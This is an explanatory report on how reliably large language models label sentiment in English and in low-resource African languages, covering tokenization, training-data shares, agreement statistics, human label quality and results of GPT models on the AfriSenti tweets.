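# How reliable large language models are as sentiment annotators in English and in languages with less training data

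## What does a language model do when it scores sentiment, and why might the language matter?

Sentiment analysis identifies the attitude or feeling a text expresses. Its basic step, sentiment annotation, assigns the text a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a score. Companies use it on customer reviews. Psychologists, political scientists and others use it on headlines and social media posts, often many thousands at a time, to follow public mood or compare groups of people.

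For most of its history, sentiment analysis relied on two kinds of program. Dictionary programs count the words in a text that appear on a fixed list of positive or negative words, so they can misjudge a word like "fine", which can mean pleasant or a penalty. Kučera and Mehl (2022) trace these programs back to the General Inquirer of the 1960s in *Beyond English*. Classifiers learn to tell positive from negative using texts that people have already labelled. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* that classifiers may need tens of thousands of labelled texts and tend to work only in the language of those texts.

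A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A researcher can describe the labelling task to it in one sentence, without a dictionary or labelled examples (a zero-shot prompt). The same sentence can be used for English, Arabic or Igbo, and the answers come back in the same form. This convenience makes the method attractive, but it also makes it easy to overlook that the answers may not be equally good in every language. Any differences in quality would come from the steps that turn posts into a published average.

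### From one post to an average

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023), in *AfriSenti*, collected more than 110,000 tweets in fourteen African languages and had native speakers label them. One tweet in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, reads "Aunt rahma i luv u wallah irin totally dinnan". They translate it as "Aunty rahma I swear I love you very much", and the human label is positive.

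To get a label for this tweet from a model, a researcher could use a prompt like the one Rathje and colleagues used. It starts with the question "Is the sentiment of this Hausa text positive, neutral, or negative?", followed by an instruction to answer only with a number (1 for positive, 2 for neutral, 3 for negative), and then the tweet. A short script inserts each tweet into this prompt and sends it to the model, which receives the English instruction and the Hausa tweet as a single string of characters.

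Software first splits the string into tokens, the units in which a model handles text, and replaces each with a number. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After a prompt of this kind, nearly all the probability should fall on "1", "2" and "3". The software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a random draw, the same tweet can receive different labels on different runs. Many newer models generate intermediate steps before the digit. The model produces the digit with the same calculation it uses to continue any other text, without a list of positive words or a separate component for sentiment.

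The script writes the digit into a table with the tweet's date and any other information the researcher has about it. If the model returns a sentence instead of a digit, the script needs a rule for handling it. In the coding above, 3 stands for negative, so a higher mean would indicate more negative sentiment. Researchers commonly recode positive as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1 before averaging. If the model labels 520 of 1,000 Hausa tweets positive, 300 neutral and 180 negative, the average is (520 − 180) / 1,000, or +0.34, which the researcher reports in the article. If the model had wrongly labelled 100 of the positive tweets neutral, the average would have been +0.24, and readers of the article could not have detected the error.

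To check for such errors, a researcher needs reference labels, the human labels used as the standard. For the Hausa tweets, Muhammad and colleagues had three native speakers label each tweet, kept the majority label, and discarded any tweet on which all three disagreed. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure how closely a model matches such labels.

The tweet to Aunt Rahma is easy to label because half of it is English, and a model that knew no Hausa could label it from "I luv u" alone. This mixing of languages, called code-mixing, is common in African social media. A Yoruba tweet from the same collection, "onírèégbè aláàdúgbò ati olójúkòkòrò", is labeled negative and contains no English, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about Yoruba.

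### What is being scored

A sentiment label is ambiguous unless we specify what it describes. In the invented post "So glad that useless minister has finally gone," the writer is happy, the attitude towards the minister is hostile, and the wording is mixed, with the positive "glad" and the negative "useless". Positive, negative and mixed are therefore all defensible labels. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, advises specifying before building or using any system whether the task concerns the writer's sentiment or the reader's, an emotional state or an attitude to a product, and a sentence or a whole document.

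The writer's feeling is the hardest of these to determine, because nobody labelling the text has access to it. *A Study on the Ambiguity in Human Annotation of German Oral History* (2022), which concerns recorded interviews, therefore refers to perceived emotion, which may be far from what the speaker felt. Sarcasm systematically separates feeling from attitude. Mohammad et al. (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, observe that a person mocking someone may be enjoying themselves while holding a thoroughly negative view of the victim. Human coders, who label texts by following written instructions, also switch from judging one of these to judging another without noticing. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a coder working on transcribed speech focused on the words "didn't really like", which expressed the emotion of other people the speaker was describing.

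An attitude towards a named target is called stance, and researchers who want to measure it do better to ask for it directly. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets on subjects such as women driving and electric cars, has labels for both stance and sentiment. For stance, coders knew the target and judged whether the author was in favour of it, against it or neither. For sentiment, they judged the tweet's emotional polarity regardless of the author's stance. A cheerful tweet against electric cars would be labelled "against" for stance but positive for sentiment, so a study that used the sentiment labels to measure support for electric cars would wrongly count it as support.

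The neutral label is also ambiguous. "Three people died in the flood" contains no sign of how its writer feels, so a researcher has to decide whether to count it as neutral or as negative because the event is bad. Prompts often leave this decision to the model. One prompt in *AfroBench* (2023), a set of tests of language models on African languages, only lists the three labels to choose from. Another defines neutral as factual, objective or without strong emotional undertones, and includes a rule to choose the dominant sentiment in mixed texts. The flood report would be neutral under the second prompt but could be labeled neutral or negative under the first.

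Annotators can sort sentiment into three classes or rate it on a scale. Three classes are easy to explain to a coder and easy to count, but they group a mild complaint with a furious denunciation. A scale keeps the difference. Rathje and colleagues asked for headlines to be rated from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), and the coders of the German interviews used a scale from −3 to 3. However, a scale requires people and models to agree on how negative, for example, a 2 out of 7 is. There is also no agreed way to convert between formats, since one researcher may treat only a 4 out of 7 as neutral and another everything from 3 to 5.

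### Three kinds of training data

A model's behaviour on a Yoruba tweet depends on three bodies of data, each with its own distribution over languages.

Pretraining text makes up by far the largest part of a model's training text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and acquires its vocabulary and grammar in each language. Companies rarely publish the exact mixture of this text, so researchers use the archives of Common Crawl as a public stand-in. Common Crawl is a foundation that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and gives it away, and many models have been trained on its archives. According to its *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl of 7 to 25 July holds 2.14 billion pages. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) lists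 the shares of eleven languages in that crawl. English has 40.58%, Russian 6.82%, German 5.99% and Hindi 0.22%. Nyanja, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, has the lowest share, about 0.0008%, or some 17,000 pages compared with about 870 million in English.

The number of speakers does not explain these gaps. The table below lists the shares beside the speaker numbers from Rathje and colleagues; the last column is calculated by division.

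| Language | Share of the July 2026 crawl (Pahuja and colleagues) | Speakers (Rathje and colleagues) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 1,450 million | about 600 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 630 million | about 22 |
| Swahili | 0.0117% | 220 million | about 1.1 |
| Yoruba | 0.0016% | 55 million | about 0.6 |
| Igbo | 0.0012% | 42 million | about 0.6 |

Kyrgyz, with well under ten million speakers, has a slightly larger share of the crawl (0.0127%) than Swahili. Rathje and colleagues count about 72 million speakers of Hausa, which is not among the eleven languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives 77 million, and reports 630 megabytes of Hausa in MADLAD, a multilingual collection of web text. That is about eight bytes, or one short word, per speaker. *AfrIFact* gives Swahili 71 to 106 million speakers and 2,400 megabytes, nearly four times as much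 text as Hausa. Wolof has 5 million speakers and 5 megabytes, or one byte per speaker. A language with many speakers can still be "low-resource" because the term refers to the amount of digital text or labelled data. *HausaNLP* (2025), a review of language technology for Hausa, describes the language as well documented but short of open text collections for many tasks.

The crawl shares are a rough proxy for the mix of languages in training text. They rely on an automatic language detector, CLD2, which can identify about 160 languages, according to Vaughan (2025) in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*. Sardinian and Chokwe are among those it leaves out, so a language can be present on the web but missing from the statistics. Other sources of training text have a different balance. Just over 10% of Wikipedia's articles are in English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety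 Readiness Report* (2026), and all 53 African-language editions together hold under 5%. Developers also filter the web text and may add more in chosen languages. These factors are unlikely to close a gap of fifty thousand to one.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. This training makes a prompt like "answer only with a number" work. The mix of languages in these instruction examples is even less well documented than in the pretraining data, and a model could in principle understand Hausa fairly well but have seen very few examples of a task carried out on a Hausa text.

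The third body of data is texts that people have labelled for sentiment. A researcher can put a few of them into the prompt as worked examples (few-shot prompting) or use many for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Languages rank differently on this kind of data. The collection of Muhammad and colleagues has 22,155 labelled tweets in Hausa and 15,130 in Yoruba, a good number for languages with so little web text. It has only 1,264 in Xitsonga, a language of Mozambique and South Africa, and so few in Oromo and Tigrinya that it has no training set for either.

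### Tokenization

A model's token vocabulary is built from training text and fixed before pretraining begins. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an algorithm goes through a large body of text and merges character sequences that often occur together into single tokens until the vocabulary is full (100,000 to 260,000 tokens in current systems). Common English words end up as one token each. A word from a language that makes up little of that text remains in several pieces. If the vocabulary barely covers a script, the pieces can be single bytes, and one Ethiopic character takes three bytes.

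Somide compared tokens per word across professional translations of the same sentences, so that differences in content could not affect the comparison. With the tokenizer listed for OpenAI's GPT-5, English needs 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Swahili 1.87, Yoruba 2.26 and Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, 8.97. Since companies charge by the token, labelling a million Amharic posts costs far more than labelling a million English ones. Much of this difference depends on the developer's choice of tokenizer. Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary and appears to cover Ethiopic characters much better, needs 3.04 tokens per Amharic word.

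The share of data in each language only partly explains these differences. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text for each language. Large differences remained. One factor was how often a language puts spaces between words, because most tokenizers cannot merge across a space. When the researchers removed that restriction, the differences shrank. They also object to counting tokens per word, since "word" has no definition that holds across languages. For example, Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can express "They wanted to catch a walrus" in one word.

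How a tokenizer splits words plausibly matters for sentiment. In Swahili, *ninapenda* means "I like" and *sipendi* means "I don't like", so a couple of letters within one word can separate praise from complaint. If the tokenizer splits those letters awkwardly, the model has to recover the negation from fragments that also appear in unrelated words. But token counts alone predict little. Somide compared them with a model's accuracy on tests of knowledge, inference and arithmetic in fifteen African languages and found no correlation. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments that also suggest token counts are an unreliable guide to quality. Wolof, for example, uses the Latin alphabet and splits into fairly few tokens, but models have hardly any Wolof text to learn from.

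Some of the difficulty comes from how the languages are written, and no tokenizer or training set will remove it. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba are tonal languages, and people posting online rarely mark tone. Muhammad and colleagues give an Igbo sentence that is an insult when spoken as a question and a compliment when spoken as a statement. Without the question mark, the two look almost identical to native speakers and models alike.

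### Reliability, validity and comparability

Three words from the theory of measurement help to keep the possible failures apart.

Reliability is whether repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. If the same model, given the same prompt, scores the tweet to Aunt Rahma 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the label is unreliable, whatever the correct score is.

A label is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. A model that labeled every post containing "love" as positive would be perfectly reliable on those posts, because it would always give them the same label, but it would always be wrong about a complaint like "I just love waiting three hours for a bus". Validity also depends on the question being asked. "Positive" is a valid label for the mood of the gleeful tweet against electric cars, but not for its author's opinion of them.

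Sentiment scores are comparable across languages only if the same score means the same thing in each. A model can rank posts correctly within each language but score one language consistently too low, which creates a false difference between them. Bias can also hide a real difference. Suppose a study reports an average of +0.34 for both Hausa and English posts. If the model tends to answer "neutral" when it meets words it has little data on, the Hausa posts were actually more positive, and a good match with human coders in English would not reveal this. Translating the Hausa posts into English before scoring might help, but the translation system can also make mistakes. Languages may also divide up emotions differently. Kučera and Mehl cite research on emotion words in nearly 2,500 languages, which found that some Austronesian languages have one word for both pity and love, and that words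 for anger are close in meaning to envy in one language family and to pride in another.

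## How is agreement with human coders measured, and how good are the human labels?

Researchers may use accuracy, F1 or kappa to measure how well a model matches human labels, and these scores can differ a good deal for the same set of labels. All three also depend on the quality of the human labels, since people often disagree about the sentiment of a text.

### One set of labels, several scores

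Suppose human coders call 50 of 100 texts negative, 30 neutral and 20 positive, and a model labels the same texts as follows.

| Human label | Model: negative | Model: neutral | Model: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Neutral | 9 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| Positive | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 26 | 24 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which model and humans agree. Here it is (40 + 15 + 16) / 100, or 0.71.

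Precision and recall describe one class at a time. The model labeled 26 texts neutral and the humans agreed on 15 of them, so its precision for neutral is 15/26, or 0.58. The humans labeled 30 texts neutral and the model labeled 15 of those neutral too, so its recall is 0.50. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.54 for neutral. F1 is 0.80 for negative and 0.73 for positive. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.69. It is slightly lower than accuracy because the neutral class, where the model does worst, makes up a third of the average but only 30 of the 100 texts.

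Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck. The humans and the model each called half the texts negative. If the model had handed out its labels at random in those proportions, the two would still have agreed on "negative" for 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, of the texts. Adding the corresponding figures for neutral (0.30 × 0.26) and positive (0.20 × 0.24) gives a chance agreement of 0.376. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

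(0.71 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.54

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The kappa of 0.54 and the accuracy of 0.71 therefore measure the same performance on different scales.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with more than two coders and with missing labels, and it can take account of how far apart two labels are. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha in the example is 0.54, like kappa. If the labels are coded as −1, 0 and +1 and each disagreement is weighted by its squared distance, alpha rises to 0.71, because 26 of the 29 disagreements are between neighbouring labels. The choice of weighting can therefore determine whether a study meets a standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout,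 Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the common threshold of 0.667 for tentative agreement, which the example meets only when disagreements are weighted by squared distance.

Many studies that use rating scales report a correlation, which is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation misses constant errors, so a model that rated every headline exactly one point too low on a seven-point scale would correlate perfectly with the human coders. Almaghout and colleagues prefer alpha partly because it reflects agreement on the scores themselves.

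### How the mix of classes moves the scores

The same model can get quite different scores when the mix of texts changes. In the table below, only the proportions of the classes vary. Within each class, the model gives each label at the same rate throughout. For example, it always recognises 80% of the negative texts and half of the neutral ones.

| Negative / neutral / positive | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
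|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

When most texts are negative, accuracy rises because the model labels negative texts well. Macro-F1 falls because the negative texts that the model mislabels as neutral now outnumber the truly neutral ones, which lowers its precision for neutral to 0.26. Kappa falls because chance agreement has risen to 0.57. Labelling every text in this collection negative would give an accuracy of 0.80, higher than the model's, but a kappa of 0 and a macro-F1 of only 0.30.

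Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a dataset in which human coders rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A coder who always answered 5 would have an accuracy of 0.89, but in their illustration such a coder's correlation is about zero.

A gap between a model's scores in two languages may therefore come partly from the texts. In the AfriSenti collection of tweets in African languages, the three sentiment classes are fairly even in Hausa and very uneven in Nigerian Pidgin. A model that read both languages equally well would probably still get different scores on them.

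### How researchers make reference labels

Muhammad and colleagues used the same three-person majority vote for most AfriSenti languages as for Hausa. For Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, two people labelled each tweet and a more experienced third person decided the final label. In Algerian Arabic, where sarcasm caused many disagreements, two more coders looked at the disputed tweets, and the team discarded those that remained unsettled. The team also excluded many sarcastic tweets from the Mozambican data. The published tweets are therefore probably somewhat easier to label, for both models and people, than the stream they came from.

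The team measured agreement between the coders with free-marginal kappa. Ordinary kappas can be low even when coders agree on nearly everything, if one class dominates, as in the 80/10/10 collection above. The free-marginal version fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of classes, which is one third here. For the model in the worked example, it rises from 0.565 on the first mix to 0.655 on the 80/10/10 mix, while Cohen's kappa falls.

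Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of how often two coders gave a tweet the same label. The last column below shows this estimate, assuming three classes.

| Language | Free-marginal kappa (Muhammad and colleagues) | Two coders agree on about |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.66 | 77% of tweets |
| Yoruba | 0.65 | 77% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.62 | 75% |
| Igbo | 0.61 | 74% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.60 | 73% |
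| Twi, Tigrinya | 0.51 | 67% |
| Mozambican Portuguese, Xitsonga | 0.50 | 67% |
| Amharic | 0.47 | 65% |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.43 | 62% |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.41 | 61% |
| Oromo | 0.20 | 47% |

The paper gives no figure for Swahili. Even in Hausa, two native speakers disagreed on nearly one tweet in four, and in Oromo they disagreed on more than half.

These kappas are not directly comparable with other types of kappa. The Nigerian tweets come from an earlier collection, *NaijaSenti* (2022), which reports Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several coders. For Pidgin with three classes, Fleiss' kappa is 0.46, while the free-marginal kappa in the table is 0.60. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of statistic, because the Pidgin classes are so uneven. The number of classes also matters, since Fleiss' kappa for Pidgin was only 0.35 with five classes.

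Coders disagree for several reasons, which an agreement statistic does not distinguish. Some tweets are ambiguous to anyone, such as an Igbo sentence that is an insult or a compliment depending on its intonation. Other tweets require knowledge that some coders lacked. Tweets from Mozambique mixed in local languages that not all coders spoke, and Xitsonga has two variants there. For Oromo, the team had trouble finding coders with a computer and reliable internet, and it saw serious quality problems even after training them.

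Coders agreed better in Yoruba than in Mozambican Portuguese, so low human agreement is not simply a feature of languages with little digital text. In a related task, though, Almaghout and colleagues found that professionals marking errors in translations agreed much less when a low-resource language was involved. Where that happens, researchers have the weakest standard for checking a model in the languages where they most need to check it.

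### What disagreement does to a model's score

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual human coders also differ from the majority label, so even a person would not get a perfect score against it. For example, suppose three coders each choose the right label for 80% of tweets and otherwise pick one of the two wrong labels at random. Any two of them then agree on 66% of tweets, which is close to the figure for Xitsonga. If researchers then discard the tweets on which all three differ, the majority label is right for 94% of the rest.

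A model that made no mistakes would have an accuracy of only 0.94 against these labels, and a fourth person as careful as the other three would have 0.76. A model with 0.76 would therefore be doing as well as a human coder, though the number looks mediocre. Real coders tend to mislabel the same difficult tweets, so the exact figures will differ, but a model's score is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how well its coders agreed.

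Majority voting has another drawback when coders share a habit. Muhammad and colleagues report that coders often marked Twi tweets as negative because they contained expressions that can be offensive. "Tweaa" was once an insult but has become playful, and young people use a phrase that literally means "stop fooling" just to say "stop". A model that labeled such tweets correctly could be scored as wrong. Majority voting also hides disagreements that stem from the coders' backgrounds, which is why the team released the individual labels. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), these labels are available for 12 of the 14 languages.

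Some researchers build reference labels by discussion. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) had one author label 210 Spanish news articles and a second person review every article. Other authors joined in when the two disagreed. The reviewer and the first author agreed on whether an article criticised the local government in 91% of cases. This figure may be slightly too high, because the reviewer received the first author's labels along with each article.

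Models can also make the first judgement. In Haman (2026), *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, two models wrote 1,000 posts about academic research, and a post received a reference label only if three leading models put it in the same one of five categories. Haman then checked the labels. The best cheap models agreed with them 97 to 99% of the time. Because the procedure removes every post on which the three models differed, the result applies to clear cases, as Haman acknowledges. It gives little idea of how well the models would label posts that people find hard.

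### Experts, students, crowdworkers and models

Whether a model labels "as well as humans" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers and students each worked in groups of three, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B labelled every sentence five times, and an expert revised an existing set of labels. The task was to identify which aspects a sentence evaluated, such as the food or the service, and whether the sentiment towards each was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. A harder version also required marking the exact words that named the aspect.

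The study measured agreement with micro-F1, an F1 score computed over all labels pooled. Two other experts labelled a separate set of 924 reference sentences. To find out how useful each source's labels were, the researchers trained further models on them and tested those models on the reference sentences. The last two columns show the results for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

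| Source of labels | Agreement, simple task | Agreement, hard task | Trained model, simple task | Trained model, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Students | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, repeated runs | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gemma's runs agreed with each other far more than any group of people did, but its labels were no more useful than the students'. High agreement between runs of one model is evidence only of reliability. Agreement among the students was low, largely because two of them had misread the instructions and marked aspects as neutral when the sentence never mentioned them. Their labels still worked well on the simple task, possibly because a majority vote removes a mistake that only one of three coders makes.

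The proportions of positive, negative and neutral labels hardly differed between the sources. The coders had more trouble deciding what a sentiment was about than whether it was positive or negative. Three crowdworker labels cost about £0.41 per sentence, while the researchers estimated that a self-hosted model cost at most a quarter of a US cent.

The expert's advantage was small on the simple task, but the gap between trained and untrained people can be much wider on harder judgements. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, the study of transcribed English talks, involved 24 students who had spent a semester learning a theory of evaluative language. They decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. The researchers used an experienced linguist's labels for 440 of the sentences as the standard.

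For emotion, Krippendorff's alpha with the linguist was 0.25 for the students and 0.37 to 0.47 for the three models. The models were also closer to the linguist on the other two categories. On whether a sentence was evaluative, Qwen reached 0.35, while the other two models only equalled the students' 0.30. All of these values are well below 0.667. The standard was also one linguist's reading, so it is impossible to know how far another expert would have agreed.

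Bermejo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for models, though on tasks that differ from sentiment annotation. The tasks were to find the municipalities an article named, decide whether it criticised the local government, and identify who was criticising whom. The human coders were 146 students at a Spanish university, who each read three articles for course credit and had to pass attention checks. All four models, from 2023 and 2024, did better than the students on every task. They did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones. Articles counted as difficult if the researchers had at first disagreed about them. The two strongest models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the expert labels at least 70% of the time on the three tasks where the instructions were identical, and the students did not.

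A model is therefore often a good replacement for a lightly trained student or crowdworker, at least in German, English and Spanish. The German study found no evidence that a model equals an expert on a hard task, but it used Gemma 3 27B, which is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues devised a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human coder. It compares the model with each coder in turn, using the remaining coders as the standard.

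1. At least three people label the same random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one coder aside. For each text, the researcher works out what share of the remaining coders chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the absent coder.
3. The researcher counts how often the model did at least as well as the absent coder, and how often the coder did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
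4. A statistical test (a paired t-test) shows whether the model's proportion is greater than the coder's proportion minus an allowance, written ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the coders are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of them, it passes.

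Suppose that on 100 tweets, the model and coder A match the other coders equally well on 70, the model matches them better on 12, and coder A matches them better on 18. Counting ties for both, the model's proportion is 0.82 and coder A's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model passes (p is about 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it does not (p is about 0.23). A model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the result depends on an allowance that the researcher chooses and has to justify.

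Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, and sentiment was among the easier tasks. On restaurant reviews labelled by ten crowdworkers, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each won against nine. On ratings of summaries, no model passed without worked examples in the prompt.

The test is least reliable when the human coders agree poorly. If the remaining coders disagree with each other, it is largely luck whether the model or the left-out coder is closer to them, so a good model can fail. But if the coders are careless, a mediocre model may look better than they do and pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by deliberately recruiting weak coders. They advise researchers to always report human agreement and, where it is low, to label more texts and set the allowance below 0.1. When the classes are uneven, a model that always gave the most common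 answer could also pass just by tying with the coders, unless the researcher gives more weight to the rare classes.

Omar and colleagues, including the three researchers who devised the original test, have since proposed a replacement that does not need the same people to label every text. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels for each, swaps one human label for the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human coders have an alpha of 0.50, it must fall by less than 0.05.

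In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test only when human alpha fell below 0.1. They therefore advise against using the test unless human alpha is at least 0.2. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, several of them from 2026, models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. All eleven text models passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets.

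Restaurant reviews are a favourable case for sentiment annotation (human coders reached an alpha of 0.72), so these passes are weak evidence that models can label tweets in Kinyarwanda or Oromo. The new test also compares the model only with the coders as a group. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of coders with different perspectives, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, even though it misrepresented the smaller one. They recommend running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from each group.

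## How closely do models match human coders in English and in other languages?

Rathje and colleagues (2024) tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) on 47,912 texts that people had already labelled, from 15 datasets in 12 languages. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the scores don't describe its current ones, but researchers still use much the same design and have the same difficulties interpreting the results.

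### GPT on fifteen datasets

The prompts followed the pattern shown for the Hausa tweet to Aunt Rahma. The researchers kept most questions close to the instructions given to the human coders. Most datasets concerned the sentiment of tweets. Others had labels for emotions, offensiveness or moral judgements. A prompt about emotions might ask which one on a list best fitted the writer's state of mind. The main results come from zero-shot prompts. When the researchers added worked examples for GPT-4, its scores rose on some datasets and fell on others.

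The table gives the average F1 for sentiment.

| Tweets | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Arabic | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
| Eight African languages (average) | 0.455 | 0.520 | 0.600 |

The Arabic figure for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain because it is 0.690 in the article's text but 0.746 in one of its tables. In English, both newer models did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because they labelled more of the neutral tweets as positive or negative. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the first 1,000 of about 12,300 English tweets, so part of the difference may come from the sample.

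The newer models were much better in the African languages. In Xitsonga, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 of 0.281, below what random guessing would achieve with three labels, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.448. In Amharic, the score rose from 0.226 to 0.646.

The models' training data may have included some of the test data. The English and Arabic tweets come from a 2017 competition and had been on the web, with their labels, ever since. Rathje and colleagues point out that the African tweets were not yet public in 2021, when GPT's training data ended. However, GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to December 2023, and the African collection came out that year. Their argument therefore does not cover GPT-4 Turbo, which scored best on the African tweets, although nothing suggests that it had learned the labels.

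GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of 213 English news headlines had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary program. This is safer evidence because researchers could get the dataset only by asking its owners, so the human ratings are less likely to have been in the model's training data.

To measure test-retest reliability, Rathje and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, on the eight African datasets, at the setting that gives the least random output. Weighted kappa between the two runs was 0.93 in Xitsonga and 0.99 in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Kinyarwanda. The model mislabelled a large share of the Xitsonga tweets, but it mostly made the same mistakes on both days. They cite other work that found lower agreement between runs several months apart.

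### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.615 on the English tweets and 0.682 on the Hausa ones. This probably doesn't mean it labels Hausa better than English, because it had read much more English and the two scores come from different tests. At least five crowdworkers labelled each English tweet, while three native speakers labelled each Hausa tweet some years later. The tweets also differ in subject and in the mix of classes, and probably in how many are ambiguous. All of these differences affect the score, along with the model's grasp of the language.

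Comparing the model with another system on the same tweets is more informative. The next table compares the best GPT version for each African language with the best fine-tuned model from the original study of the tweets. The fine-tuned model was trained on other labelled tweets from the same collection.

| Language | Best GPT version (F1) | Fine-tuned model (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.622 | 0.830 | −0.208 |
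| Twi | 0.505 | 0.675 | −0.170 |
| Xitsonga | 0.448 | 0.607 | −0.159 |
| Hausa | 0.682 | 0.826 | −0.144 |
| Yoruba | 0.681 | 0.800 | −0.119 |
| Swahili | 0.560 | 0.657 | −0.097 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.661 | 0.726 | −0.065 |
| Amharic | 0.646 | 0.640 | +0.006 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.720 | −0.120 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest in Xitsonga but trailed the fine-tuned model by the most in Igbo. In Hausa, the fine-tuned model matched the coders' labels with an F1 of 0.826, so GPT-4 Turbo's lower score was mostly due to the model and not to ambiguous tweets. In Amharic, neither system scored above 0.65. Two Amharic coders gave the same label to only about 65% of the tweets, so inconsistent labels may have lowered both scores.

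GPT's advantage over other systems depends on how strong those systems are. The GPT models beat their rivals in English and Arabic, but those rivals dated from 2017 and one was a simple word-counting classifier. When Rathje and colleagues compared GPT with stronger systems from 2019 and 2020 on two related tasks, detecting emotions and offensiveness, it trailed by about as much in English as in Indonesian or Turkish. For emotions, the best GPT model scored 0.782 against 0.785 in English and 0.785 against 0.795 in Indonesian. For offensiveness, it scored 0.746 against 0.829 in English and 0.762 against 0.826 in Turkish. These results show no sign that GPT did worse in Indonesian or Turkish than in English.

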